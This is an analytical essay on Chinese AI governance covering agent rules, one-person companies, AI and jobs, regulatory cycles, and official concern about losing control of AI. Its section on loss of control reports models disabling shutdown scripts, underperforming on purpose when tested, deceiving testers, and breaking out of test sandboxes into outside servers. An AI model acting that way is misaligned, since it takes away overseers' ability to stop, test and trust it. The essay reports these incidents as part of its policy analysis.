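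If the cap trader lets an agent answer his messages, it may also be able to read his customers' addresses and reach his payment account, and a malicious add-on could copy the addresses and account details. In May, according to Geopolitechs' translation, the CAC official who presented the agent opinions warned of leaked private data, unauthorised actions and loss of control over an agent's behaviour. The official did not name any product, and neither the warning nor TC260's guide to deploying agents bans installing OpenClaw.

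### What the agent opinions ask for

The agent opinions define an agent as a system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act on its own. (Sinocism prints the Chinese definition beside the English.)

The opinions sort decisions into three levels: those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make by itself. The user keeps the right to know what the agent has decided and the final say over it. The opinions don't list which decisions belong at each level. In the cap business, the owner might be the only one allowed to take out a loan, while the agent might need his approval to pay a supplier but not to choose the colour of a cap.

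The owner's final say gives him less control when there is too much to check. If he spent five minutes on each of 2,000 designs a month, he would need about 167 hours, roughly a full-time job, before checking any payments or messages. He will probably give his agents a general permission and check a few results. That would satisfy the wording of the opinions, but he wouldn't know about most of what his company was doing.

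The opinions apply filing, testing and recalls only to "sensitive sectors and key industries", which they don't name. But they support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, the media and public security, and Geopolitechs expects strict treatment of finance, government approvals and the courts too. Entertainment and office work get lighter rules, based on self-assessment, reporting and supervision by platforms. Most one-person companies would presumably fall under these lighter rules, though an owner who used agents to publish news might not.

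The opinions don't settle who pays when an agent causes harm. They encourage platforms to set out each side's responsibilities in their rules and user agreements, and they propose digital identities for agents without making agents liable. If one of the trader's agents copied a rival's design, the rival would probably sue the trader. The trader might then blame the model's developer, but the developer's user agreement might put the risk back on the trader. The top court's September provisions would help a judge decide whether the developer was at fault. Before those provisions, Phoebe Zhang (2026) reported in *Surge in AI-related court cases* that calls for a comprehensive law were growing as AI disputes multiplied.

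The official text of the agent opinions contains no penalties and no effective date. The opinions are easy to confuse with the human-like AI rules, which do carry fines, because both cover emotional dependence among children and older people. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, thinks the opinions are aimed at governments, state-owned enterprises and the big platforms, and expects narrow laws on particular risks to follow, according to *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

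The opinions don't mention one-person companies or the jobs that agents might replace. They do suggest using agents to help with labour disputes and unpaid wages, but the labour ministry was not one of the bodies that issued them.

### A source of work that needs few workers

The cap trader's success is only partly good for officials who want jobs, because he had meant to hire people. The same drawback applies to another of Xinhua's examples, Yao Zhenguo, a data analyst in Shanghai who uses AI to do the accounts of more than 100 small businesses. His system takes 15 minutes to do work that takes a traditional finance team five hours. If 100 clients each need this once a month, a team would spend 500 hours a month on it and Yao's system 25, a difference of about three full-time jobs. However, some of these clients may never have employed a bookkeeper.

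One-person companies also create work elsewhere, such as making and shipping the caps, and a business that exists only because agents made it cheap to start has not directly taken anyone's job. But the number of entrepreneurs looks small beside the number of new graduates. One cluster in Shanghai had attracted more than 500 entrepreneurs by early 2026. If all 800 communities had 500 members each, which is probably an overestimate, they would hold 400,000 people, or about 3% of the 12.7 million students expected to graduate from university in 2026.

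Many of those graduates are having trouble finding work. The August figures below come from *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (Cheng, 2026), and the October figures come from *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (钛媒体, 2026), which reports the statistics bureau's release.

| Urban unemployment | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 16 to 24, excluding students | 18.9% | 17.2% |
| Ages 25 to 29, excluding students | 7.5% | 7.3% |
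| Ages 30 to 59, excluding students | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| All ages | 5.3% | 5.1% |

The August rate for the youngest group equalled the highest since China adopted its current method in 2024. An earlier series, which included students, had passed 20%. Youth unemployment rises every summer when graduates start looking for work, so the fall by October doesn't mean the problem is going away. The overall rate was comfortably within the government's target of about 5.5% (Xinhua, *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall*, 2026).

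AI and weak demand could both explain the gap between young and older workers, and the unemployment figures can't separate their effects. Zhaopeng Xing, an economist at the bank ANZ, lists both among the causes in *China at risk of increased youth joblessness as labour distress spreads* (2026). AI agents are good at the routine tasks that companies give to beginners. But a slump would produce much the same gap without any AI, because companies usually stop hiring before they dismiss people.

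Some kinds of job loss are more dangerous than others to a government worried about social stability. When a factory replaces 1,000 workers at once, they know one another, have the same complaint and can gather at the factory gate. If 1,000 companies each decide not to hire one graduate, the graduates may never meet, and none of them can be sure that AI was the reason. If this inference from the research on censorship and protest is right, officials will worry more about sudden dismissals than about one-person companies that never hire. Their policies on AI and jobs partly fit that prediction.

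### Dismissals in court

Chinese courts have sided with some workers who lost their jobs to AI, Pak (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*. One case came from Hangzhou, the city where the cap trader replaced a planned team with agents. A court there ruled that a company had unlawfully dismissed an employee after automating the job, according to iXBT, a Russian technology news site.

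The New York Times' *AI大国を目指す中国が｢AIリストラ｣を許さない理由* (2026), published in Japanese translation, treats a ruling of this kind as a sign of what the government wants. That is plausible, since Chinese courts answer to the Party and publicity for such a ruling warns other employers. However, judges may have just applied ordinary labour law, which requires employers to have a recognised reason to dismiss someone. A ruling for the worker would be likely in either case.

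The rulings may not deter many companies. According to ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss*, the worst outcome for an employer is having to pay the severance it already owed the worker. If an employee earns 10,000 yuan a month and an agent can do the job for 1,500, the company saves 8,500 yuan a month and recovers a severance payment of 60,000 yuan in about seven months. Even if a court doubled the payment, the company would recover it in about 14 months.

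Protection from dismissal also doesn't help people whom a company never hires. It could even discourage hiring slightly, because an entrepreneur who expects trouble dismissing staff has one more reason to use agents from the start. Large companies can pass work to one-person companies, as the four in Chongqing did, and later stop without dismissing anyone.

### How employment policy changed during 2026

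In January 2026 the labour ministry promised an official document on AI's effect on jobs, according to Xinhua's *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs* (2026). For a while the government mostly stressed the jobs that AI would create. In March the labour minister, Wang Xiaoping, spoke of using AI to expand opportunities for the year's graduates. Shujing He, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, said in Gulf Times' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs* that spreading AI seemed to be a higher priority than preventing job losses.

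Officials became more cautious over the summer. Huang reports in *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs* that a five-year employment plan in June called for both new AI-related occupations and stable employment in labour-intensive industries. In July four agencies, including the labour and planning ministries, called for a system to assess AI's effect on employment and for steering innovation towards uses that create jobs, according to Jiemian News.

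The most detailed policy came on 16 October, when the State Council's General Office issued 18 measures on AI and employment. The office wants AI used first in dangerous jobs and jobs that employers struggle to fill. In labour-intensive industries, officials are to control carefully how widely, intensively and quickly companies use it. The office encourages companies that use AI on a large scale to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they would warn affected workers in advance and help them move to other jobs.

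When an AI project needs approval to enter a market and could cause heavy job losses, officials are also to assess those losses as part of the approval review. Officials in Wuhan, for example, would presumably have to consider taxi drivers' livelihoods before letting Baidu add several hundred driverless cars. The cap trader's decision to use agents instead of a team would not be reviewed this way, because he didn't need a permit.

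Like the agent opinions, the October document sets no penalties. It also continues to promote AI businesses through state investment funds and special loans to qualifying companies.

Concern for stability probably helped motivate the October measures. They bring AI into the government's existing arrangements for preventing mass unemployment, with early warnings, contingency plans and a joint response to labour disputes. The instructions to prepare for mass unemployment are firmer than the suggestion that companies give workers notice, which is consistent with a fear of sudden, concentrated job losses. But the State Council can give orders to officials more easily than to private companies, which may explain the difference in wording.

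Concern for workers would produce many of the same policies as fear of unrest. The measures include retraining, help with finding work, unemployment benefits for insured workers and better insurance for people without a regular employer. Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, told Beijing Daily that the aim was to prevent a huge short-term shock to the labour market. He argued that if change comes gradually, workers can learn new skills or move to other industries. A democratic government facing an election might want the same thing, so the policy is much weaker evidence of a special fear of unrest than the law's test for "social mobilisation" is.

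### Controlling a company without staff

The agent opinions don't discuss how well China's existing controls would work on a one-person company, so this has to be inferred from the rules.

Such a company is in one respect easier to control than a large one, because it has a single owner whom officials can identify, fine or summon, and who can't blame a subordinate. But the owner may know little about what dozens of agents are doing and may not be able to pay for serious damage.

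The state also loses employees as a source of information about the company. Employees can report fraud or complain to the labour bureau about unpaid wages. A company with one worker also can't have a Party cell, which requires three Party members. The Party could organise owners through the support communities instead, but it would learn less about each business.

Records may replace some of what officials used to learn from employees. The agent opinions propose ways to trace and verify what agents do in important settings, perhaps with blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. An investigator could learn more from a complete log of 80 agents than from what 80 employees remember. But someone has to require the log, keep it and have a reason to read it, and the opinions do not yet oblige the cap trader to keep one.

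Licensing rules can be a poor fit for these companies. One entrepreneur told Xinhua that, for a licence to run a commercial internet information service, the local regulator wanted proof that three people in charge had paid social insurance through the company for at least a month. A solo owner would therefore have to hire at least two people before applying. The rule was presumably meant to keep out shell companies, but for an owner who uses AI agents it mostly adds two salaries. Zhong Bo, chairman of the technology company XGIMI, has called for a separate legal framework for "digital one-person enterprises", according to China Daily.

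The owner of a business run by AI agents often wouldn't have to file. The cap trader, for example, uses agents within his own business to serve customers abroad, so he probably doesn't have to file, though the company whose model he uses may have to.

Officials can influence a very large number of one-person companies through the much smaller number of big companies these businesses depend on. A typical OpenClaw user needs a model developer to answer each request and a messaging app to pass on instructions, and many also need a cloud company or an online marketplace. Model providers already have to report illegal use they discover. Using big companies this way would make officials rely more on the same private platforms whose power they tried to reduce in 2020 and 2021.

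An owner can avoid some of these companies. OpenClaw's code is public, and an owner with a powerful enough computer can run a downloaded model on it, so no developer sees the requests. A foreign marketplace has little reason to report to the CAC. The cap trader would still need a factory and clearance from Chinese customs, but an owner selling videos or software abroad would need neither.

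## Fear of losing control of AI itself

Some Chinese scientists and officials worry about future AI systems that nobody could switch off, not even the companies that built them or the Party. The danger would come from the AI itself, rather than from citizens, entrepreneurs or foreign buyers. The cap trader, by contrast, can still switch off his 80 agents, though he may not know what most of them are doing.

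Chinese leaders' fear of losing control of AI is easy to overestimate. They have been asking for "controllable" AI since at least 2018, but officials use the word in three ways, two of which have nothing to do with AI escaping human control.

### Three meanings of "controllable"

All three concerns appear in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a guidance document that the standards committee wrote under the CAC's direction.

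Controllable AI sometimes means AI whose output is politically reliable. The drafters warn that false or biased training data can disturb the "alignment" of a model's values and lead it to produce illegal information. Western researchers mostly use "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intended. In China, illegal information includes whatever Article 4 of the 2023 rules bans, so a truthful model could count as badly aligned.

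Officials also call technology controllable when it is secure and home-grown. Xi applied the usual phrase, *zizhu kekong* ("self-reliant and controllable"), to AI hardware and software when he spoke to the Politburo in April 2025. The framework lists the risk that "individual countries" will use export controls to cut off chips, software and services. In June 2026 Yang Jianlei wrote in the Party magazine *Red Flag Manuscript* that dependence on others for advanced training chips was one of China's main bottlenecks.

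The remaining meaning is that people can stop the system. The framework describes reports of models that avoided being shut down by changing or disabling the shutdown script, and of others that deliberately performed badly when they detected a test. It says such behaviour threatens the "interruptibility" of AI.

A model trained on Huawei chips whose output always followed the Party line would be controllable in the first two senses, even if it copied itself to another computer whenever someone tried to shut it down. An American model that always shut down on command would be controllable only in the third sense.

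Xi's call in 2018 for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI is therefore poor evidence that he feared AI escaping human control. His recent wording is more specific. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). That is hard to interpret as a remark about chips, although he may well have meant control by the Party's leaders.

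### How loss of control entered policy

In July 2024 the Third Plenum of the Party's Central Committee, a meeting that sets the direction of policy for several years, adopted a resolution that called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. This line appears in a passage on public safety, near food, medicines and biosecurity, while the resolution deals with online content elsewhere. This suggests that leaders had begun to see AI as a possible source of disasters as well as of forbidden speech. But it is only one line in a long document, and Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, judged that Beijing's growing concern was still linked to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

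TC260 published the first version of its framework two months later and has revised it every September since.

| Version | What it adds on loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control |
| 2.0 (2025) | AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence; preventing loss of control becomes a governing principle |
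| 3.0 (2026) | Reported cases of models resisting shutdown, deceiving testers and breaking into outside systems; a warning that AI is starting to improve itself |

In 2024 the drafters wrote only that they could not rule out such behaviour in the future. The main change by 2026 was that they could describe a reported incident, in which a model had broken out of a test environment and entered a real system.

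In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. They agreed to protect data, study the risks of the most advanced systems and have teams attack their models to find weaknesses, but they did not agree to stop at any particular level of danger.

In February 2025 Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing universities and laboratories. It was meant to be China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States, but it has no regulatory power. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a planned world AI organisation would replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety. That body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, was established in Shanghai in July 2026,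 according to Xinhua.

Almost none of this is binding. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar, told the state broadcaster 央视新闻 (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026) that the framework isn't mandatory, but that regulators can use it as a standard when judging a company. The agent opinions mention "operational loss of control" but don't bind developers either. The ethics measures of March 2026, with their outside reviews, probably come closest to a binding safeguard.

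Companies take the tests required for filing most seriously, but TC260's standard for those tests does not include escape from human control among its 31 risks. A model that sabotaged its own off switch could therefore pass if its answers were acceptable.

### Would the Party restrain a rival that isn't human?

There is a popular argument that the Party has more reason than most governments to restrain very capable AI. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, describes China's AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. Spelled out, the argument for restraint needs five premises:

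1. The Party does not tolerate organised power that it can't control.
2. A sufficiently capable AI could become such a power, or could give that power to the company running it.
3. China's leaders believe this could happen soon enough to matter.
4. Controlling the people who build and run AI would not be enough to prevent it.
5. Holding AI back would endanger the Party less than going ahead.

The first premise is the strongest. The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 fits it well, and Ant was only a payments company.

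The second is plausible, and TC260 has said much the same since 2024. But an AI that obeyed the Party would also be unusually valuable to it. Any government depends on police, censors and soldiers who might refuse an order, and obedient machines could replace some of them. A party that never intends to leave office therefore has special reason both to want very capable AI and to fear it.

The third premise is hard to verify because the leaders' private views are secret and the Party's own publications disagree. In a June article, Yang called AI a tool with no will of its own and treated panic about machines replacing humans as a confusion that could lead to strategic mistakes. Thompson (2026) writes in *How China Thinks About AI* that several experts long insisted China wasn't "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AI with roughly human abilities across the board is coming and will change everything.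 In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe this but don't yet take seriously AI far beyond human ability. If officials think the same way, they would worry much more about jobs and cyberattacks than about a machine taking over.

Many people in China would reject the fourth premise. According to *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report carried in The Straits Times, Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and rounding up those responsible. This confidence is fairly reasonable for a chatbot on a Chinese company's servers, because the CAC can suspend the service and the state controls its networks far more tightly than most governments do.

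This confidence makes less sense for models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can switch off every copy. It also assumes that people will notice a problem in time. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, two OpenAI models broke out of their isolated environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, apparently to find material about the test. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a commentary from the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, compared them to an exam candidate who leaves the hall to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. In August, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got past the limits of a British government testing environment.

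The argument mostly fails at its last premise, because pausing alone could give the United States a decisive lead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China's leaders put the risk of losing control of their AI at 4% if they race ahead and 2% if they pause. They put the risk of a decisive American lead at 10% if they race and 30% if they pause alone. If both outcomes are equally bad for the Party and only one can happen, pausing alone raises the total risk from 14% to 32%. If the United States pauses too, the risk of an American lead stays at 10% and the total falls to 12%. A leader who sincerely feared AI could therefore refuse to slow down alone and still favour a joint slowdown that both sides could verify.

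China's rivalry with the United States also affects what its officials see as dangerous. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. A weaker Chinese AI industry would presumably make that threat worse.

State support for AI adoption does not rule out a fear of losing control, because a government could put ordinary AI into every factory while restraining the few laboratories trying to build something much more capable. But there is little sign of such restraint. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and the national AI fund has invested in DeepSeek. Framework 3.0's drafters call promoting AI innovation the first priority, though in the same sentence they make preventing risk the starting point and the goal.

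### Chinese views of a slowdown

The argument was tested in 2026, when leading American developers began to call for slower progress. In June and July, Sam Altman of OpenAI, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said that safety might require it. Chinese media gave these statements some coverage, but officials did not respond.

In an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed "pacing the frontier". He argued that the United States could slow down only as far as its lead over China allowed. To protect that lead, he wanted tighter controls on chip exports and action against Chinese firms that train their models on the output of American ones. China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War script".

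Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, argue that this was mainly a reaction to what Amodei wrote about China. When a proposal comes with an attack on the Party, they write, the Party will always answer the attack. The official silence over the summer supports them, since those earlier calls for a slowdown drew no such anger. (Amodei's essay also got more attention, which could explain part of the difference.)

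Beyond the official reaction, they found scepticism in China's technology and policy circles but not outright rejection. Some doubted Amodei's motives and others doubted that a slowdown could work, much as critics in the United States did. In conversation, some influential members of the policy community said they were increasingly worried about the most advanced AI and were interested in pacing as one response. Outsiders can't check these conversations or tell how much influence the speakers have. Still, people in China have little to gain from privately telling foreign researchers that they sympathise with an idea their foreign ministry has just attacked.

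Other prominent figures reject a slowdown on its merits. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum on 2 December that "development is paramount." According to Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, he wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding it back. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has said Chinese developers may need to go faster. Companies that are behind have an obvious reason to dislike a slowdown, because it could keep them behind. Huawei has a further interest because it sells AI chips.

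China and the United States have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to slow its development. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that when Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. After another meeting in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and his treasury secretary said humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's published account of that meeting was short and added little.

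### Diplomacy, censorship or real concern?

One sceptical view is that Chinese talk of losing control is mostly diplomacy. China gains influence if developing countries see it as the responsible AI power, and TC260 publishes its framework in English as well as Chinese. The *Qiushi* commentary on the Hugging Face break-in also fits this view. It blamed the incident partly on America's preference for markets over safety, and concluded that refusing to develop AI was "never" the answer.

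Another view is that "safety" still means control of content. Chen's essay is the best evidence for this. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, notes that Chen never mentions human extinction in it and focuses on deepfakes and influence operations that could damage social stability. But Chen runs the state security ministry, so he would probably write about hostile influence whatever other officials thought of rogue AI.

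Neither view explains the framework's technical detail very well, because a committee interested only in diplomacy or censorship would have little reason to discuss shutdown scripts and models that hide their abilities. Some Chinese scientists have also warned bluntly of the danger. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, said in July that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always existed, according to 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). He is not a marginal figure, since the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published a conversation with him about superintelligence in January.

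In mid-November the Party journal *Qiushi* warned that during an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself, AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. A summary on its website later that month added that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called the article the strongest language on the subject so far in such an authoritative outlet, though it may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Even so, a Party journal would hardly have printed the warning if the leadership thought the idea absurd.

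The concern is probably real, and it seems to be growing among experts and some officials. It has had much less effect on binding rules than the fear of unrest or forbidden speech, and no rule yet clearly requires a developer to delay a model because it resists being shut down. The remedies *Qiushi* proposed in November were also mild. They included better monitoring, shared safety tools and international cooperation that would begin with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. The journal also called for safety "red lines" but did not specify where to draw them.

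## Economic growth as a limit on control

China has set no firm limits on dangerous AI, probably partly because such limits could slow an industry its economy needs. The same concern has softened rules on ordinary AI, including some the CAC had wanted to be strict.

For the Party, growth is a political aim as well as an economic one. Its leaders don't face competitive elections, so they justify their rule by pointing to results. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, lists economic growth, social stability and nationalism among the sources of the Party's legitimacy. Capable Chinese AI supports both growth and national pride, because it shows that China can match the United States. A rule that holds AI companies back therefore hurts the Party politically, even if it protects the Party in some other way.

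China's leaders seem to want economic output and national strength for their own sake, as well as for stability. Growth can support stability because people without work are more likely to protest. But a government that wanted growth only to keep people employed would favour businesses that hire a lot of them, and China also invests heavily in AI models and robots that may eliminate more jobs than they create.

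### How the 2023 rules changed

The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, when the economy was weak. Singer and Sheehan report that growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022, that the property market was in crisis and that many local governments could not pay salaries. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% that June. ChatGPT had shown that Chinese AI was behind, and new American export controls threatened the supply of advanced chips.

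The final text followed in July. The table compares it with the draft, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*.

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Companies must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to make it more so |
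| Scope | Services to "the public", which the draft doesn't define | Services to the public, with an exemption for organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public |
| Security assessment and filing | Every public service, before launch | Only services that could influence or mobilise the public |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months | Retrain the model, with no deadline, and report the content to the authorities |
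| Penalties set by the rules | Warnings, suspension or termination, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and suspension, but no fines |
| Help for industry | One article | Three articles, which promise "tolerant and cautious" regulation and more public data for training |
| Political content | Bans on subversion, separatism and similar content | The same bans, plus harm to national security and the nation's image |

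(The English translation makes the draft's scope look wider than it was, as if it covered all research. The Chinese text links research to serving the public.)

The draft's requirement that training data be true was nearly impossible to meet. Suppose a company trains a model on a billion web pages, and one in a thousand contains a false statement. A million pages would break the rule, and nobody could find them all. Under the final text, the company complies if it makes a serious effort to filter them out. Sun and Zeng describe this as a move from judging results to judging conduct in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*.

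Engineers' objections could explain that change, but not why regulators dropped the fines, which were easy enough to impose. Regulators also removed a ban on profiling users from their conversations, though companies could have obeyed it without much difficulty. Both decisions helped companies, and removing the ban did so at users' expense.

Regulators tightened the draft's controls on political speech. They lengthened the list of banned political content, made users as well as companies responsible for complying with it, and added a duty to report illegal output.

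### Who pushed for the changes

Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing milder wording. Baidu, which had released a limited version of its Ernie Bot a month before the draft, lobbied quietly for similar changes. Sun and Zeng write that comments from the phone maker Xiaomi, four facial recognition companies including SenseTime, and research institutes connected with the industry ministry also seem to have influenced the text. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan called a failure to develop the greatest threat to security in the title of her analysis of the result. This was a clever argument to make to security officials because it let them loosen the rules without appearing to care less about security.

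The consultation closed on 10 May and the CAC approved the final version internally on 23 May, according to Sun and Zeng. Thirteen days is a short time to read the comments and rewrite a regulation, so perhaps the CAC had already accepted that the draft was too strict, or other parts of the government had told it so.

The NDRC is the most obvious candidate. It signed second, after the CAC, which Singer and Sheehan treat as a sign of influence. The order may be partly protocol, because the six bodies after the CAC follow the order of the State Council's usual list of its departments. The NDRC's signature is itself better evidence, since it had not signed the rules on recommendation algorithms or deep synthesis.

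Ministries that join a rule late sometimes add a clause to it. In a 2024 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan traced the ban on anti-competitive algorithms in the 2022 rules to the market regulator, which signed only the final version. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) could have added the articles on helping industry in the same way, though Sun and Zeng think comments from companies and experts may explain them.

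### The cycle theory

Singer and Sheehan see the 2023 retreat as one stage in a cycle. In their theory, Beijing tightens control of AI when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak. When leaders think China is behind, they need its companies to catch up and must avoid frightening investors, but once they think it has caught up, they expect control to do little harm. They are also more inclined to tighten control when the economy is strong, because it can absorb the damage.

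| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | The economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind the United States | Growth of about 6.5% a year; Chinese start-ups' share of world AI equity funding rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017 | Plans, subsidies and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely caught up, and ahead in facial recognition | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | The crackdown on big platforms; rules on algorithms and deep synthesis |
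| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI |
| Since early 2025 | Near the frontier, after DeepSeek's R1 | Weak; venture funding for AI start-ups fell by almost half in a year | Unsettled |

The leading agency changed along with the policy, from the science ministry to the CAC and then, in part, to the NDRC.

In the first three periods that Singer and Sheehan cover, policy followed leaders' view of the technology more closely than it followed economic growth. From 2017 to 2019, policy was loose while the economy was growing well and leaders thought Chinese AI was behind. The crackdown began in late 2020, a year of 2.3% growth, and the CAC and its partners finalised the deep synthesis rules in November 2022, another year of weak growth. These figures, which are Singer and Sheehan's own, don't quite support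 their claim that technological confidence and economic growth moved together until 2025.

That view is hard to observe, however. Outsiders infer it partly from what the government does, and if a crackdown counts as evidence of confidence, confidence can't also explain the crackdown. Three completed periods are also very few for a theory about cycles, especially when the authors chose where each period began and ended after seeing what happened.

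### Strong AI companies in a weak economy

In 2025 and 2026, confidence in China's technology was high while its economic growth was weak. An NDRC official said in November 2026 that China led the world in the speed of AI development and the scale of AI use, People's Daily Online reported. The government had set a growth target of 4.5% to 5% for the year, its lowest in decades, according to AFP's *China's third-quarter growth narrowly beats forecasts*. Growth was 4.3% in the second quarter and 4.5% in the third. Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026) reports that high-tech manufacturing grew by 14.3% in the first nine months, while retail sales of goods rose by only 1.1%. Foreign trade was booming, so the weakness was mostly in consumer spending in China.

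The rules should have tightened in these two years if confidence matters more than growth, and stayed loose if growth matters more.

| Measure | Direction | Which factor it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling rules, March 2025 | Tighter | Confidence |
| Digital IDs, which move identity data from companies to the state, 2025 | Tighter | Confidence |
| Law on the private economy, May 2025 | Looser | Weak growth |
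| State Council policy on AI Plus, August 2025 | Promotes AI | Weak growth |
| Human-like AI rules, April 2026 | Tighter, with concessions to companies | Mostly confidence |
| Manus order and the new investment and exit rules, April to September 2026 | Tighter | Confidence, or rivalry with the United States |
| Agent opinions, May 2026 | Promote AI, with no penalties | Weak growth |
| Top court's provisions on AI disputes, September 2026 | Lenient on companies' liability | Weak growth |
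| Measures on AI and jobs, October 2026 | Slightly tighter, with no penalties | Neither |

The evidence for a return to control is mixed. The strongest evidence is the rules on human-like AI. Regulators added fines to these rules after the draft, in the same basic range as the fines they removed from the generative AI rules in 2023.

The October measures on jobs are a problem for the economic half of the theory, which holds that weak growth loosens the rules on AI. In 2023 a weak economy was a reason to let AI companies grow. By 2026, with youth unemployment high again, a weak economy was also a reason to control how quickly labour-intensive industries adopt AI. Perhaps weak growth loosens the rules only while officials expect AI to create more jobs than it destroys.

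Wider use may explain the new rules better than confidence does. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) cites an official report of more than 700 million users of generative AI in June 2026, 98 million more than six months earlier. Zheng Ning, a law scholar in Beijing, told the newspaper that policy focused first on technological breakthroughs, then on governance as misuse became a bigger risk. On this view, companion apps would have attracted rules once enough teenagers used them, regardless of how proud leaders were of DeepSeek. But wider use doesn't explain why the rules became milder in 2023, when use was growing fast.

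The same report counts about 20 AI regulations since June 2025. The count is weak evidence of tighter control, because ministries were also issuing guidelines on how to use AI in schools, hospitals and trade.

Singer and Sheehan acknowledge that their theory gives no clear forecast when its two factors conflict, so neither strict nor lenient regulation in 2026 could have refuted it. An economic recovery would be a better test. If growth picked up and Chinese models stayed near the frontier, but regulators kept loosening the rules, that would be strong evidence against the theory. The theory would also fail if Chinese AI fell far behind during a slump and Beijing cracked down on AI companies without a scandal to provoke it.

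### AI Plus

China also pursues growth through an AI policy programme called AI Plus (often written "AI+"), which aims to spread AI through the rest of the economy, as the earlier "Internet+" campaign did for online services. In mid-2025 Singer and Sheehan described it as more of a "policy meme" than a plan, because it assigned no tasks to particular ministries. That August, a State Council policy added adoption targets. In November 2026 NDRC officials said that China would deepen the programme through 2030 to create new sources of growth, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

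The programme depends on cheap models. Training an advanced model is far too expensive for most provinces, but they can download DeepSeek or Qwen and adapt it for their hospitals or factories. Hotels use DeepSeek for customer service, and officials have used it to help find missing people. Such large spending can still be wasteful. Singer and Sheehan point out that mobile payments and online shopping made money early in the Internet+ years, while many AI applications struggle to make a profit and some of the local governments buying them are deeply in debt.

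Officials seem to know about this risk. NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi said in July 2026 that AI-related industries were still growing by more than 30%, and cited an estimate of 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment in a national computing network by 2030. He also warned localities not to rush in all at once, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal.

Much of AI Plus barely conflicts with censorship. If a steelworks uses a model to find cracks in metal, it doesn't matter what the model would write about Tiananmen. The 2023 rules exempt the steelworks as long as it doesn't offer the model to the public. The CAC can therefore be strict with public chatbots without slowing the steelworks' use of AI.

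### Strict on speech, lenient on industry

Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China controls information strictly and treats the AI industry leniently at the same time, instead of switching between control and growth. She attributes the leniency partly to the state's own investments in AI, the rivalry with the United States and the damage done by the earlier crackdown. She also judged in 2024 that harms such as job losses and invasions of privacy did not yet threaten political stability.

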